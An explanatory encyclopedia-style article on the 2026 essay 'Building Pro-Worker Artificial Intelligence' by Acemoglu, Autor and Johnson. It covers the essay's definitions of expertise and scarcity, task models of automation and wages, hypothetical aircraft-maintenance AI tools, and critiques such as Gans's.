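# "Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence": the 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson

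## The paper, its authors and the economics it builds on

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) is a policy essay by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It discusses how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the value of human work. The authors call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think companies could build a good deal of pro-worker AI but mostly pursue AI that takes tasks away from people, and they propose nine directions for public policy that might change this.

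### Publication and authors

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote the essay *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' papers for discussion, released a version as Working Paper 34854 in the same month.

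The two abstracts are almost identical, but each qualifies a different claim. In the Hamilton abstract, market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, and the nine policies "might reshape incentives". In the NBER abstract, the failures "may lead to underinvestment", and the policies "would change incentives". The authors' two-page summary, *Building pro-worker AI*, is firmer than the essay. They write in the essay that giving workers a say over AI "could prove valuable", but in the summary that it "is essential". The essay is probably the better guide to what they would defend, because only the essay gives reasons.

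The release came with an online discussion on February 25, 2026, which Natasha Sarin of Yale University moderated. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu set out the theory, Autor the examples and Johnson the policies. Acemoglu said that AI has "tremendous potential to create new tasks" but is not heading in that direction. Johnson called the current path regrettable and avoidable. Autor sounded less ambitious when he spoke of "steering it modestly" toward socially useful ends.

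Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson. The prize honored "studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2024*, and had nothing directly to do with AI or automation. The essay relies more, throughout, on Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo on automation and on Autor's research on which tasks computers take over and which new kinds of work appear. Its framework and much of its evidence therefore come from its own authors and their regular collaborators.

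Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson direct the Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work at MIT. The center grew out of an earlier initiative that they also ran, which became part of it on July 1, 2025, according to MIT. At the public launch on November 3, MIT News' *Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work Launches* reports, Acemoglu argued that pro-worker AI may need public money for different kinds of AI system, built around "domain-specific, reliable knowledge". This is a stronger claim than the 2026 paper makes. It describes pro-worker AI as "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different way of using existing or forthcoming technology. If that technology is enough, policy has to change what companies build with it. Otherwise, somebody has to pay for basic research first.

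### Where the idea comes from

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described a "very close coupling" between people and computers. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and do the evaluating. The computer would help them think a problem through as well as solve it once it had been stated. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson quote the paper twice and adopt its vision. They introduce J. C. R. Licklider as an MIT computer scientist, but according to History of Information's *Licklider Describes "Man-Computer Symbiosis"*, he was at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman when the paper came out.

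Licklider may not have expected the partnership between people and computers to last. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Man-Computer Symbiosis* cites Bardini's reading that Licklider expected machine thinking eventually to surpass human direction and become independent of it. The 2026 essay leaves this out, although one of the main disputes over its argument is how long a partnership between experts and AI would last.

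The economic side of the idea comes from *Power and Progress*, a history of technology that Acemoglu and Johnson published in 2023. In it they argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, which Johnson explains in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* as the notion that better technology brings higher wages, more opportunity and better health. They give cases in which the gains went elsewhere. MIT Sloan's *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) retells one from medieval England, where farming and building techniques improved and Canterbury Cathedral went up, but peasants had no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that people choose the direction of technology, and that these choices determine who gains.

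In September 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson joined Autor in writing a policy memo, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, which applied the lesson to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) contrasted an "automation path" with a "human-complementary" one and saw the best prospects for the second in education, health care and skilled trades such as plumbing and electrical work. They suggested that an electrician who cannot diagnose a rare fault alone might be able to with the right tool. Acemoglu (2023) used the same example in testimony to the US Senate that November, and the 2026 paper describes an actual Schneider Electric product of this kind.

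The memo had five policy recommendations:

- equal tax treatment of workers and machines
- limits on workplace surveillance, along with more say for workers
- research money for tools that complement people
- a federal center of AI expertise
- advice from that center on which tools public schools and health programs should adopt

All five of the memo's proposals reappear in some form among the 2026 paper's nine directions. Antitrust enforcement, legal protection for workers' expertise and looser occupational licensing are new. The ninth, prize competitions, was part of the memo's research proposal.

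The larger change is in the theory. In 2023 the authors wrote approvingly of "leveling workers up", for example by letting nurses do work that had required a doctor. In 2026 they sort technologies into five categories, one of which is tools that level expertise. They rate this category as ambiguous, because the nurse gains but the doctor's expertise may become less scarce. Only technology that creates new tasks counts as unambiguously pro-worker. This is a tougher standard than the 2023 memo's. The memo based its optimism on three studies, of programmers, writers and customer service agents who worked with AI. The 2026 paper cites none of them. The workers did existing tasks faster, and in two of the studies the least capable or least experienced gained most. Under the 2026 categories, such results would mostly count as doing old tasks better or as leveling.

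Some still use "pro-worker AI" more loosely. MIT Sloan's *What is pro-worker AI?*, which draws on the memo, defines the term as generative AI that "complements humans and augments their skills". A tool can fit this definition and still fall into one of the 2026 paper's ambiguous categories.

### The worry the essay starts from

The essay opens with a survey finding that 52 percent of US workers were worried about AI in 2024. Among those who used AI at work, 42 percent expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not use it. From this gap, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson conclude that the worry is "not a simple case of fear of the unknown".

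The figures come from Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), which is based on a survey of 5,273 employed adults conducted between October 7 and 13, 2024. The 52 percent were worried about how AI may be used in the workplace in the future, which is a little broader than worry about one's own job, while 36 percent said they were hopeful. Asked about their own opportunities in the long run, 32 percent expected fewer, 6 percent expected more and 31 percent expected little difference.

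The comparison between users and non-users is weaker than it looks in the essay. Pew Research Center's more detailed chapter, *Workers' views of AI use in the workplace*, reports that 21 percent of non-users had not heard of AI use in the workplace at all, so they could hardly predict its effects. Without them, the share of non-users who expected fewer opportunities rises from 30 to about 38 percent, and the gap between users and non-users shrinks from twelve points to roughly four. Users were also more likely to expect more opportunities (15 percent against 5), so people who worked with AI expected it to matter more, in both directions. Only 16 percent of workers counted as users at the time. None of this makes the worry unreasonable, but the survey does not really show that using AI makes workers more pessimistic.

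### Tasks, the labor share and AGI

Economists in this tradition describe what workers might lose in terms of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces something of value and that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. A teacher, for example, plans lessons, explains, marks tests, keeps order and talks to parents. Software that marks the tests takes over one task and leaves the rest of the job, perhaps with more time for it. Whether the teacher ends up better off depends on which task the software took over, whether the remaining tasks need know-how that few people have, and whether the job gains any new ones.

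Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call tasks the "building blocks of work" and add that one can define them broadly or narrowly. This flexibility is useful, but they judge a technology by whether it creates new tasks, so the verdict can depend on how a task is defined. Suppose an electrician uses an AI tool to repair a fault that she couldn't repair before. If her task is "repairing electrical faults", she is doing the same task better, but under a narrower definition she has a new task.

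The second concept is the labor share, the part of income or value added that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. (Value added is what a firm's output is worth minus the materials and services that it buys in.) With *w* for the average wage, *L* for the number of workers and *Y* for value added,

labor share = *wL* / *Y* = *w* / (*Y* / *L*).

The right-hand side is the wage divided by output per worker, so the labor share falls whenever wages grow more slowly than productivity, even if wages are rising. In a workshop with ten workers who each earn $60,000 and value added of $1 million, the labor share is 60 percent. A machine then takes over some of the tasks, leaving six workers who each earn $70,000, and value added grows to $1.2 million. The remaining workers earn more than before, but the labor share has fallen to 35 percent.

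According to the essay, something like this happened in US manufacturing, where labor's share of value added fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Labor's share of national income fell much less, from 58 to 52 percent. The essay also has a chart, with data from Our World in Data, in which the labor share of Northern America's gross domestic product in 2020 is 60.5 percent. The United States makes up most of that region's economy, so the 52 and 60.5 percent figures can hardly measure the same thing. The two sources most likely count labor income differently, for instance the earnings of the self-employed, but the essay does not reconcile them. The direction of change within one series is still informative, but the levels of the two series are not comparable.

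The third is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson quote this definition on their first page, but later use the term for machines that "exceed all human capabilities". A system that did most paid work better than people but fell short at some things would meet only OpenAI's definition. Their claim that AGI is "distant" is much easier to defend under their own definition than under OpenAI's, yet a system that met only OpenAI's would be enough to upset the labor market.

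### The argument as a chain of premises

The steps below are a reconstruction, because the essay does not number the steps of its argument. The argument rests on the value judgment that raising the market value of human work is worth giving up some cheaper goods or faster automation. The authors' reasons for this judgment are that automation widens inequality, and that job losses, especially where they are concentrated, bring family breakdown, drug abuse and early death. They grant in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" are not always the same. For someone who accepts the value judgment, the argument runs as follows.

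1. Expertise gives labor much of its value. Employers pay well for know-how that they need and that few people have. The authors allow that minimum wages, unions and social norms matter as well.

2. Only new tasks reliably raise that value. Automation makes existing expertise less valuable, and the remaining kinds of technological change can push wages either way. This is a claim about what one can count on in advance, so a tool that creates no new tasks may still turn out well for the people who use it.

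3. AI can create such tasks. Older software followed fixed rules, which suited it to routine work. AI can deal with unstructured information and so can help in work that calls for judgment, which by now is most of what people do.

4. The full replacement of experts is distant. A tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless, the authors argue, whereas an adviser can be useful and still make mistakes. A lot hangs on this step, because the ability that lets AI advise an expert might also let it do without one. They raise that objection themselves and answer that replacement will succeed in some cases and collaboration in many more. They also have a fallback: nobody can be certain when AGI will come, so it makes sense to prepare for futures without it.

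5. The market undersupplies pro-worker AI. By the authors' own description the evidence here is "anecdotal" and their assessment "informal". It would not be enough to show that such tools are rare, since they might be rare because they are hard to build or because customers get more from automation. The premise needs a reason why private incentives go wrong, and the candidates are managers who want to depend less on their workers, developers whose business already rests on automation, and a research culture that prizes AGI above everything else.

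6. Public policy can correct this. Governments would have to tell pro-worker tools from the rest, and the authors concede that it is "challenging to target human-complementary work in the abstract", which is why they start with health care and education, where public money already pays for much of the work. At the launch Acemoglu added that leaving the job to government alone would not succeed, and that the priorities of researchers inside the AI industry would have to change too.

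## What makes a technology pro-worker: expertise and scarcity

### The definition and its two parts

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those "that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Under this definition, a technology must enable people to do something they could not do before, or could not do as well, and their expertise must become more valuable as a result. By value they mean market value, which for most workers means pay.

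A technology can meet one condition and fail the other. A device that let untrained people repair aircraft would expand what they can do, but it would make a trained mechanic's knowledge less valuable. If the device also got planes back into the air sooner, pilots would spend less time on the ground and become more valuable, although they couldn't do anything new. Neither effect would be enough to make the device pro-worker.

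Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson vary this definition. In their two-page summary, they leave out the clause about capabilities and require only that skills and expertise become more valuable. Later in the essay, their main criterion is that a technology makes expertise "more useful rather than less necessary". In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* (June 2026), Johnson describes pro-worker AI as a way of using AI that "increases the demand for human expertise".

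Some technologies would count as pro-worker under one of these versions but not another. Know-how can be very useful and still earn no extra pay, as with literacy in rich countries today. Higher demand does not guarantee higher pay either, because the number of people with the know-how may grow too. If a tool doubled the need for nursing and tripled the number of people who could do it, it would pass Johnson's test, but nurses' pay would probably fall. The definition at the start of the essay is the strictest, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson mostly follow it when they judge particular technologies.

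### Skills, expertise and scarcity

"Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes skills from expertise, though the words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. Skills are broad abilities such as analytical reasoning, leadership, dexterity and creativity. They help in many jobs, so they tend to keep their value for a long time. Expertise is know-how for particular tasks, such as welding, baking, coding or sewing, and is of little use outside them. A new technology can quickly make a given kind of expertise obsolete or valuable.

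Translation is an example of the first. The authors think that knowing a foreign language will remain useful, but that AI clearly threatens what professional translators can charge for their expertise, and the number of translators in the United States has already fallen modestly. Data science went the other way. US statistical agencies did not recognize the occupation until 2018, and by 2024 it had 246,000 workers with median earnings of $113,000. (The authors date the job title to a 2008 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, but the article they cite is from 2012.)

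Expertise earns a premium only if it is both necessary for an economically valuable activity and scarce, meaning "not abundantly available or readily produced". Children's safety depends on school crossing guards, much as passengers' safety depends on air traffic controllers. Yet crossing guards, like the flaggers who direct traffic around construction sites, typically earn around $40,000 a year, while controllers earn about $145,000. The guards' expertise isn't scarce, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the job in one to three days. A controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Schools short of guards could train teachers, parents or even air traffic controllers to do the job, but crossing guards could not fill in for controllers at an airport.

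The two jobs also differ in stress and responsibility, so scarce know-how may not explain the whole pay gap. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call it only the "principal" answer. Still, it is hard to dispute that pay depends a lot on how difficult a worker is to replace. An awkward consequence is that anything that keeps people out of an occupation, whether long training or a restrictive license, protects the pay of those already in it.

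### Three tools for aircraft maintenance

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson apply their definition to US aircraft mechanics and technicians (AMTs), whose job requires vocational training and federal certification. There were 161,000 AMTs in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The three AI tools in the example are hypothetical, so their effects are assumed, even where the paper says that field trials "have demonstrated" a benefit.

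The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and other sensors, plus software that tells the wearer what to do. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain an aircraft. Airlines gain because they no longer need certified people, and passengers may gain from lower fares and fewer delays. People who would otherwise have had worse-paid jobs also gain, because they can now become technicians. Existing technicians keep their expertise but lose out, because an airline has no reason to pay for it if a novice with the device does just as well. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect technicians' pay to fall even if airlines hire more of them. The developers' long-term goal is a robot that needs no technician.

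Ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft are a real case of this kind. They removed the need to know a city's streets and to have a medallion, the permit to operate a taxi. "Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" puts the rise in the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs between 2000 and 2018 at around 60 percent, but the figures in its endnote, 288,971 and 780,371, imply 170 percent. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker, though they acknowledge that the newcomers "vastly outnumber" the drivers who were there before.

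The AMT Assistant needs a trained technician to use it. The technician uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the software recommends tests and repairs, advises on regulations, completes the paperwork and forecasts when the plane can fly again. It also generates realistic practice cases. Airlines get better and cheaper repairs, and junior technicians learn faster and can take on work that usually goes to senior colleagues. Senior technicians can handle rare faults that they couldn't before, but they also face more competition for the difficult work they already did. Whether they gain or lose overall depends on how much of the work is new and how much is old work that juniors can now do, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider the tool "much closer to pro-worker AI", but call its leveling effect "a mixed bag for workers".

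AMT Liftoff trains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, first in a virtual workshop and then with live support on the job. The trainees gain a new line of work, the space companies gain staff, and their customers benefit. Nobody loses, because "by assumption, there are almost no incumbent aerospace technicians". Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call only this one of the three tools unequivocally pro-worker.

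A lot depends on that assumption. The companies that the paper names, among them SpaceX and United Launch Alliance, already fly rockets, so somebody already looks after those rockets. The demand for spacecraft technicians comes from the growth of the space industry, not from Liftoff. Liftoff makes the training quicker and cheaper. That increases the supply of scarce know-how and, by the paper's reasoning, keeps pay lower than it would be without the tool, though nobody experiences this as a loss because nobody had the higher pay.

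Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson come close to this point when they imagine AMT Liftoff II, a later version that brings in competitors for the technicians the first one trained. They say this "worries us less", since "most people dislike competition in practice". But someone could say the same to the senior technicians who complain about the AMT Assistant, or to the taxi drivers.

### What happened to pay when jobs lost tasks

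In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) used four decades of US data to try to measure how much scarcity affects pay. The 2026 essay takes much of its account of expertise from their work.

They start with a model that ranks tasks from least to most expert. A worker with expertise *e* can do every task up to that level and none above it. They label each occupation by its most expert task, *φ*, and anyone who takes the job must do all of its tasks that machines do not do. Machines can do the expert tasks up to a level *I*, which rises over time, while some generic tasks that any worker can do always remain. A worker can therefore enter an occupation if

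*φ* ≤ max(*e*, *I*).

As long as *I* is below *φ*, automation raises experts' pay, because machines take over their easier tasks, each worker produces more, and outsiders still can't enter the occupation. When *I* reaches *φ*, machines take over the last expert task. Anyone can then enter, and pay drops at once to that of inexpert work. In this model, automation always increases total output but never makes everybody better off.

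To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay, so they used the rarity of words. People tend to develop special terms for things they deal with often but others seldom mention, so a task description containing a word like "conduit" probably refers to expert work. A rare word signals more expertise if it belongs to a recognizable field, as "elasticity" does to economics, than if it could turn up anywhere, like "pernicious". Autor and Thompson scored words with an index built from 60,000 text samples, then averaged the scores over each task description and over all the tasks in an occupation. They compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to work out which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained.

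The measure gives some odd results. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. Executives score lower than their pay would suggest, because descriptions of their work are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Across all occupations, however, higher scores go with higher pay. An occupation with one standard deviation more expertise paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 in 2018 (a log point is roughly one percent for small differences). *Beyond Job Displacement*, a plain-language essay by Autor and Thompson (2026), reports this range as the result after controlling for education and type of occupation, but in the 2025 paper these are the figures without controls. With both controls, they shrink to about 7 and 12.

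The paper's main example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. The tasks that accounting clerks lost were mostly simple bookkeeping, and they kept the problem solving. Inventory clerks lost mostly tasks that had required some training, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking, which nearly anyone can do.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
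| Tasks lost to computers | mostly inexpert | mostly expert |
| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Real hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |
| Workers × hourly pay | $21.2 to $20.2 million (−5%) | $7.7 to $18.4 million (+139%) |

The last row is a simple multiplication that Autor and Thompson do not make. Accounting clerks' expertise became more valuable, but total pay in the occupation fell slightly. Total pay for inventory clerks more than doubled. This increase is not the same as a gain for workers, because many of the additional inventory clerks would have earned something elsewhere, and the growth of online retail probably created much of the demand for them. Still, it is unclear which of the two changes was better for workers. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson write that neither outcome is inherently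 good or bad and that the answer depends on "your starting point and society's goals".

The 303 occupations show a similar pattern. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise of an occupation's tasks predicted about 18 percent higher pay, though expertise usually changed by much less than that. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation also predicted about 5 percent fewer jobs over a decade, relative to other occupations. Autor and Thompson found that occupations that gained tasks tended to have more jobs and higher pay, whatever happened to their expertise.

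The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on employment. In their closest approach to a causal test, Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's change in expertise from the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay then rose and fell as their model predicted. They found almost no effect on employment until they left out four occupations in which jobs had collapsed, such as telephone operators. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do, and that assumption may fail for other jobs as it did for these four. Even for pay, changes in expertise explained only about 4 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for the other factors in the analysis.

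These results also differ from the story about the Automator, in which the existing technicians take a pay cut. Average pay in an occupation can also fall because less qualified people join it, even if no one already there earns less. Autor and Thompson think both things happened but could not confidently separate them. They describe their evidence as "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems about right.

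### Gans's objection to the definition

In a post titled *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition "contains a paradox". Expertise in Autor's sense is a capability that few people have. If a tool expands workers' capabilities, more people have them, so those capabilities become less scarce and their price should fall. Expanding capabilities would then make expertise less valuable, while the definition requires it to become more valuable.

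Gans compares this with education. When only a few people could read and write, those few did very well. Universal schooling ended their advantage, and Gans cannot recall anyone complaining that it was not pro-worker. Yet it does the same thing as the "expertise-leveling" tools that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson rate as ambiguous. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes up the objection in *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy*, arguing that spreading skills may help more workers overall while cutting the pay advantage of people with rare ones. Autor sounded more like these critics in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), which presented the chance to "extend expertise to a larger set of workers" as the opportunity that AI offers.

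In his post, Gans is a little unfair to say that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call their definition "innocuous". They say that it reads that way but is in fact "a demanding definition that many technologies fail to meet".

The objection fully applies to the Automator, which lets everyone maintain aircraft and so eliminates the premium for that skill. With the AMT Assistant, the conflict arises only in work that senior technicians were already doing. Where technicians repair faults that nobody could repair before, their expertise has a new use, and demand for it may grow along with supply. Liftoff creates no visible conflict at first, because the need for spacecraft technicians is growing so quickly. "Paradox" is therefore too strong a word. The two halves of the definition are compatible whenever demand for some kind of expertise grows faster than the number of people who have it. But this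 depends on the market at a particular time as well as on the tool's design, so Liftoff could stop being pro-worker even if its design stayed the same.

A harder problem is that the phrase "human skills and expertise" does not specify whose. Suppose 100 technicians earn $79,000 each, and a tool lets 50 more people do their work, which lowers pay to $60,000. Total pay in the occupation rises from $7.9 million to $9 million. But if the newcomers used to earn $45,000 each, they gain $750,000 in total, while the original technicians lose $1.9 million. Workers as a group are worse off, and the money has gone to airlines or passengers. With 150 newcomers at the same pay, the newcomers would gain $2.25 million and workers as a group would be better off. Gans accepts that workers' total income can fall when expertise spreads, just as an industry makes less profit under competition than under monopoly.

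Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson reserve the word "unambiguously" for technology that "creates only winners", so they do not have to weigh a junior technician's gain against a senior technician's loss. Mass education fails this test, as does almost everything else that changes who can do what.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have a reason for not judging technology by capability alone. The ultimate expansion of capability would be a tool that lets anyone do anything without training or judgment. They grant that it "would have many virtues", but it would also leave human work with little or no scarcity value, and most people live on what they earn from their work. Schooling expands capability far less. It takes years, so it spreads expertise without making it instantly available to everyone, and people who can read can go on to learn skills that are still scarce. This seems to be the best reply to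 Gans's comparison, though the paper does not make it.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also say that technologies outside their definition are "not necessarily socially undesirable", and they concede that pro-worker and socially desirable are not always the same. On that reading, universal schooling could benefit a society enormously without being unambiguously pro-worker.

The answer is consistent, but it makes the label less useful as a guide to policy. The fact that a technology is not pro-worker is no longer a reason to discourage it, and being pro-worker is not enough to justify a subsidy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson seem to accept this in practice, since the looser licensing they propose would let nurse practitioners compete with doctors.

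## Five kinds of technological change and what each does to wages

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson judge a technology by its effect on the tasks in a job: who does them, how productively, and whether any are new. They distinguish five kinds of change and take most of their examples from electrical wiring.

### The categories

Labor-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at tasks they already do. An electrician who switches from a manual wire stripper to an electric one does the same work faster. Capital-augmenting technology makes machines more productive at tasks they already do, as when a lighter, faster electric stripper replaces an older one. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, such as a robot that installs cable on construction sites without an electrician. New task creation gives people work that nobody did before and that requires new expertise. Ethernet, fiber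 optics, and heating and lighting that respond to whether a room is occupied made the wiring of buildings more complicated, and workers had to learn how to plan, install and maintain it.

Expertise-leveling technology lets people with less training do an existing task. The paper's example is the pulse oximeter. Measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood used to take one person to draw the blood, another to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can read the number off the device.

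Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect these effects:

| Kind of change | Example | Labor productivity | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | electric stripper instead of a manual one | up | up or down | about the same | ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | lighter, faster electric stripper | up | up or down | about the same | ambiguous |
| Automation | cable-installing robot | up | down | down | no |
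| New task creation | ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | up | up | up | yes, unambiguously |
| Expertise-leveling | pulse oximeter | up | up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | up or down | ambiguous |

Gans guesses that an ordinary person would call labor-augmenting, leveling and task-creating technologies pro-worker, but not the other two. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are stricter because they ask what happens to pay after prices have adjusted and competitors have arrived. The productivity column is slightly oversimplified. They mention in an endnote that a firm can automate just to weaken its workers' bargaining power, which raises profits without raising output.

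### A model with a hundred tasks

All the categories except leveling come from *Tasks at work*, a handbook chapter by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025). Its mathematics is fairly complex, but a simplified version is enough to show where most of the conclusions about wages come from.

Suppose that production requires 100 equally important tasks, and that each is done either by people or by machines. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. This means that when a task becomes cheaper, firms use more of it, by just enough to keep their total spending on it the same. Each task then always receives one percent of income. If people do 60 of the tasks, workers receive 60 percent of income, so the labor share *s* is simply the fraction of tasks that people do. With output *Y* and *L* workers, the average wage is

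*w* = *s* × *Y* / *L*.

A technology can therefore change the average wage by changing output per worker or by changing *s*, the fraction of tasks that people do. Suppose a technology raises output by 3 percent with the same number of workers. If it only makes people or machines better at what they already do, *s* stays at 60 percent and wages also rise by 3 percent. If it automates six human tasks, *s* falls to 54 percent and wages fall by 7.3 percent (0.54/0.60 × 1.03 = 0.927).

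| What happens to tasks | Done by people | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 of 100 | +3% | +3% |
| Machines take over six human tasks | 54 of 100 | +3% | −7.3% |
| Machines take over six human tasks | 54 of 100 | +11.1% | no change |
| Six new human tasks replace six machine tasks | 66 of 100 | +3% | +13.3% |
| Six new human tasks come on top of the old ones | 66 of 106 | +3% | +6.9% |

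Automating six tasks therefore lowers wages unless output rises by at least 11.1 percent. The gain from new tasks depends on whether they replace old ones. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) models them as new versions of existing tasks, so the total number of tasks need not grow. In the 2025 chapter, new tasks add to the total, so each older task gets a slightly smaller share of income, and the gain in the example is about half as large as it would be if new tasks replaced old ones.

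### Does automation lower wages?

The 3 percent rise in output was an assumption, and the effect on wages depends heavily on it. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo instead derive the rise in output from what the machines cost, and they conclude that automation always raises the average wage. Firms adopt a machine only if it is cheaper than the worker, so production costs fall. If the market is competitive and firms can buy any number of machines at a constant price, the saving doesn't go to the owners of machines, so it must go to workers, through higher pay or cheaper goods.

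Suppose that the machines in the example do the six tasks at 20 percent lower cost. The average wage then rises by 2.5 percent. Output rises by 13.9 percent, but nearly nine-tenths of the additional output goes to pay for machines, and the labor share still falls from 60 to 54 percent. A 7.3 percent fall in the average wage could happen if the stock of machines were fixed, the case in which Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation may reduce wages, but not in this version of the model.

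So the claim that automation lowers the labor share is better supported than the claim that it lowers pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson mostly respect this difference, writing that automation "could undercut wages" but "unambiguously" reduces labor's share in the affected sectors.

The optimistic result about average wages also depends on assumptions about the labor market. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that most basic task models assume perfectly competitive labor markets with full employment. In these models, workers who lose their tasks move smoothly into other work, perhaps at lower pay, so no electrician spends a year unemployed or never works again.

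Automation can raise the average wage while sharply reducing the wages of one group. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo calculated the effects of automation that affected only workers who had not finished high school and raised the economy's productivity by 1 percent. The average wage would rise by 1.5 percent and college graduates' wages by about 8 percent, but the affected workers' wages would fall by about 22 percent. The damage is worst with what Acemoglu and Restrepo have called "so-so" automation, where workers lose their tasks to a machine that is only slightly cheaper, leaving hardly any saving to share.

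Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo also studied wages from 1980 to 2016 for 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, gender, race and whether they were born abroad. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 percent relative to other groups. They estimate that automation explains 55 percent of the changes in wages between groups but added only 4.4 percent to the average wage over the 36 years. New tasks explain 9 percent of the changes and added 7.1 percent to the average, with the most educated gaining most.

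In a survey of the empirical literature, Restrepo found "wide qualitative support" for task models and for the harm automation does to displaced workers. The number of educated workers grew a great deal after 1980, which should have lowered their relative pay. After accounting for this, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo find that their model leaves about 82 percent of the shift in demand between groups unexplained. Employment also responded more strongly than the model can account for. They suspect that both puzzles arise because the model assumes competitive labor markets. The evidence supports the direction of the effects reasonably well, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

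### Better tools for the same task

A tool that makes workers more productive could reduce their pay, because they may produce more than customers want at the old price.

Suppose that the number of cable installers is fixed and a new tool doubles the amount of cable each of them installs. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, so that a price cut of 1 percent makes customers want about *e* percent more. To sell twice as much, installers have to accept a price 2^(−1/*e*) times the old one. Leaving materials aside, each installer's pay is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of

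2 × 2^(−1/*e*) = 2^((*e*−1)/*e*).

If *e* is 0.5, the price drops to a quarter of its original level and pay halves. If *e* is 2, the price drops by only 29 percent and pay rises by 41 percent. If *e* is 1, pay doesn't change and customers get the whole benefit.

This example exaggerates the changes in wages because it fixes the number of installers. If installers could move freely between trades and earn their old pay elsewhere, their number would change instead of their wages. At *e* = 0.5 the trade would need 29 percent fewer installers, and at *e* = 2 it would need twice as many. Most trades are presumably somewhere between a fixed workforce and free movement, so when fewer workers are needed, some leave and the rest accept lower pay.

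Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call the effect of worker-augmenting tools on pay ambiguous. A 2025 chapter by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo is more pessimistic about the people who use the tools. It treats elasticities below one as the realistic case for tasks, uses 0.5 in its calculations, and finds that most of the benefit goes to other workers. If better tools for people without a high school diploma raised the economy's productivity by 1 percent, those people's own wages would fall by 2.1 percent and everybody else's would rise by 1.9 to 2.8 percent. Users' own wages fall at all five education levels considered, although the fall is practically zero for high school graduates. These losses are small next to those from automation, but they make "it augments workers" a poor argument for a tool meant to raise those workers' pay.

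The essay and the chapter differ on capital-augmenting technology. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson rate its effect as ambiguous, because the price of cable installation might fall faster than output rises. According to the chapter, better machines for tasks that machines already do raise the wages of *every* group, and at elasticities below one they also increase the labor share. One example is more powerful software that replaces an older way of managing inventory. No worker loses a task, and cheaper inventory management leaves more money to spend on tasks that people do.

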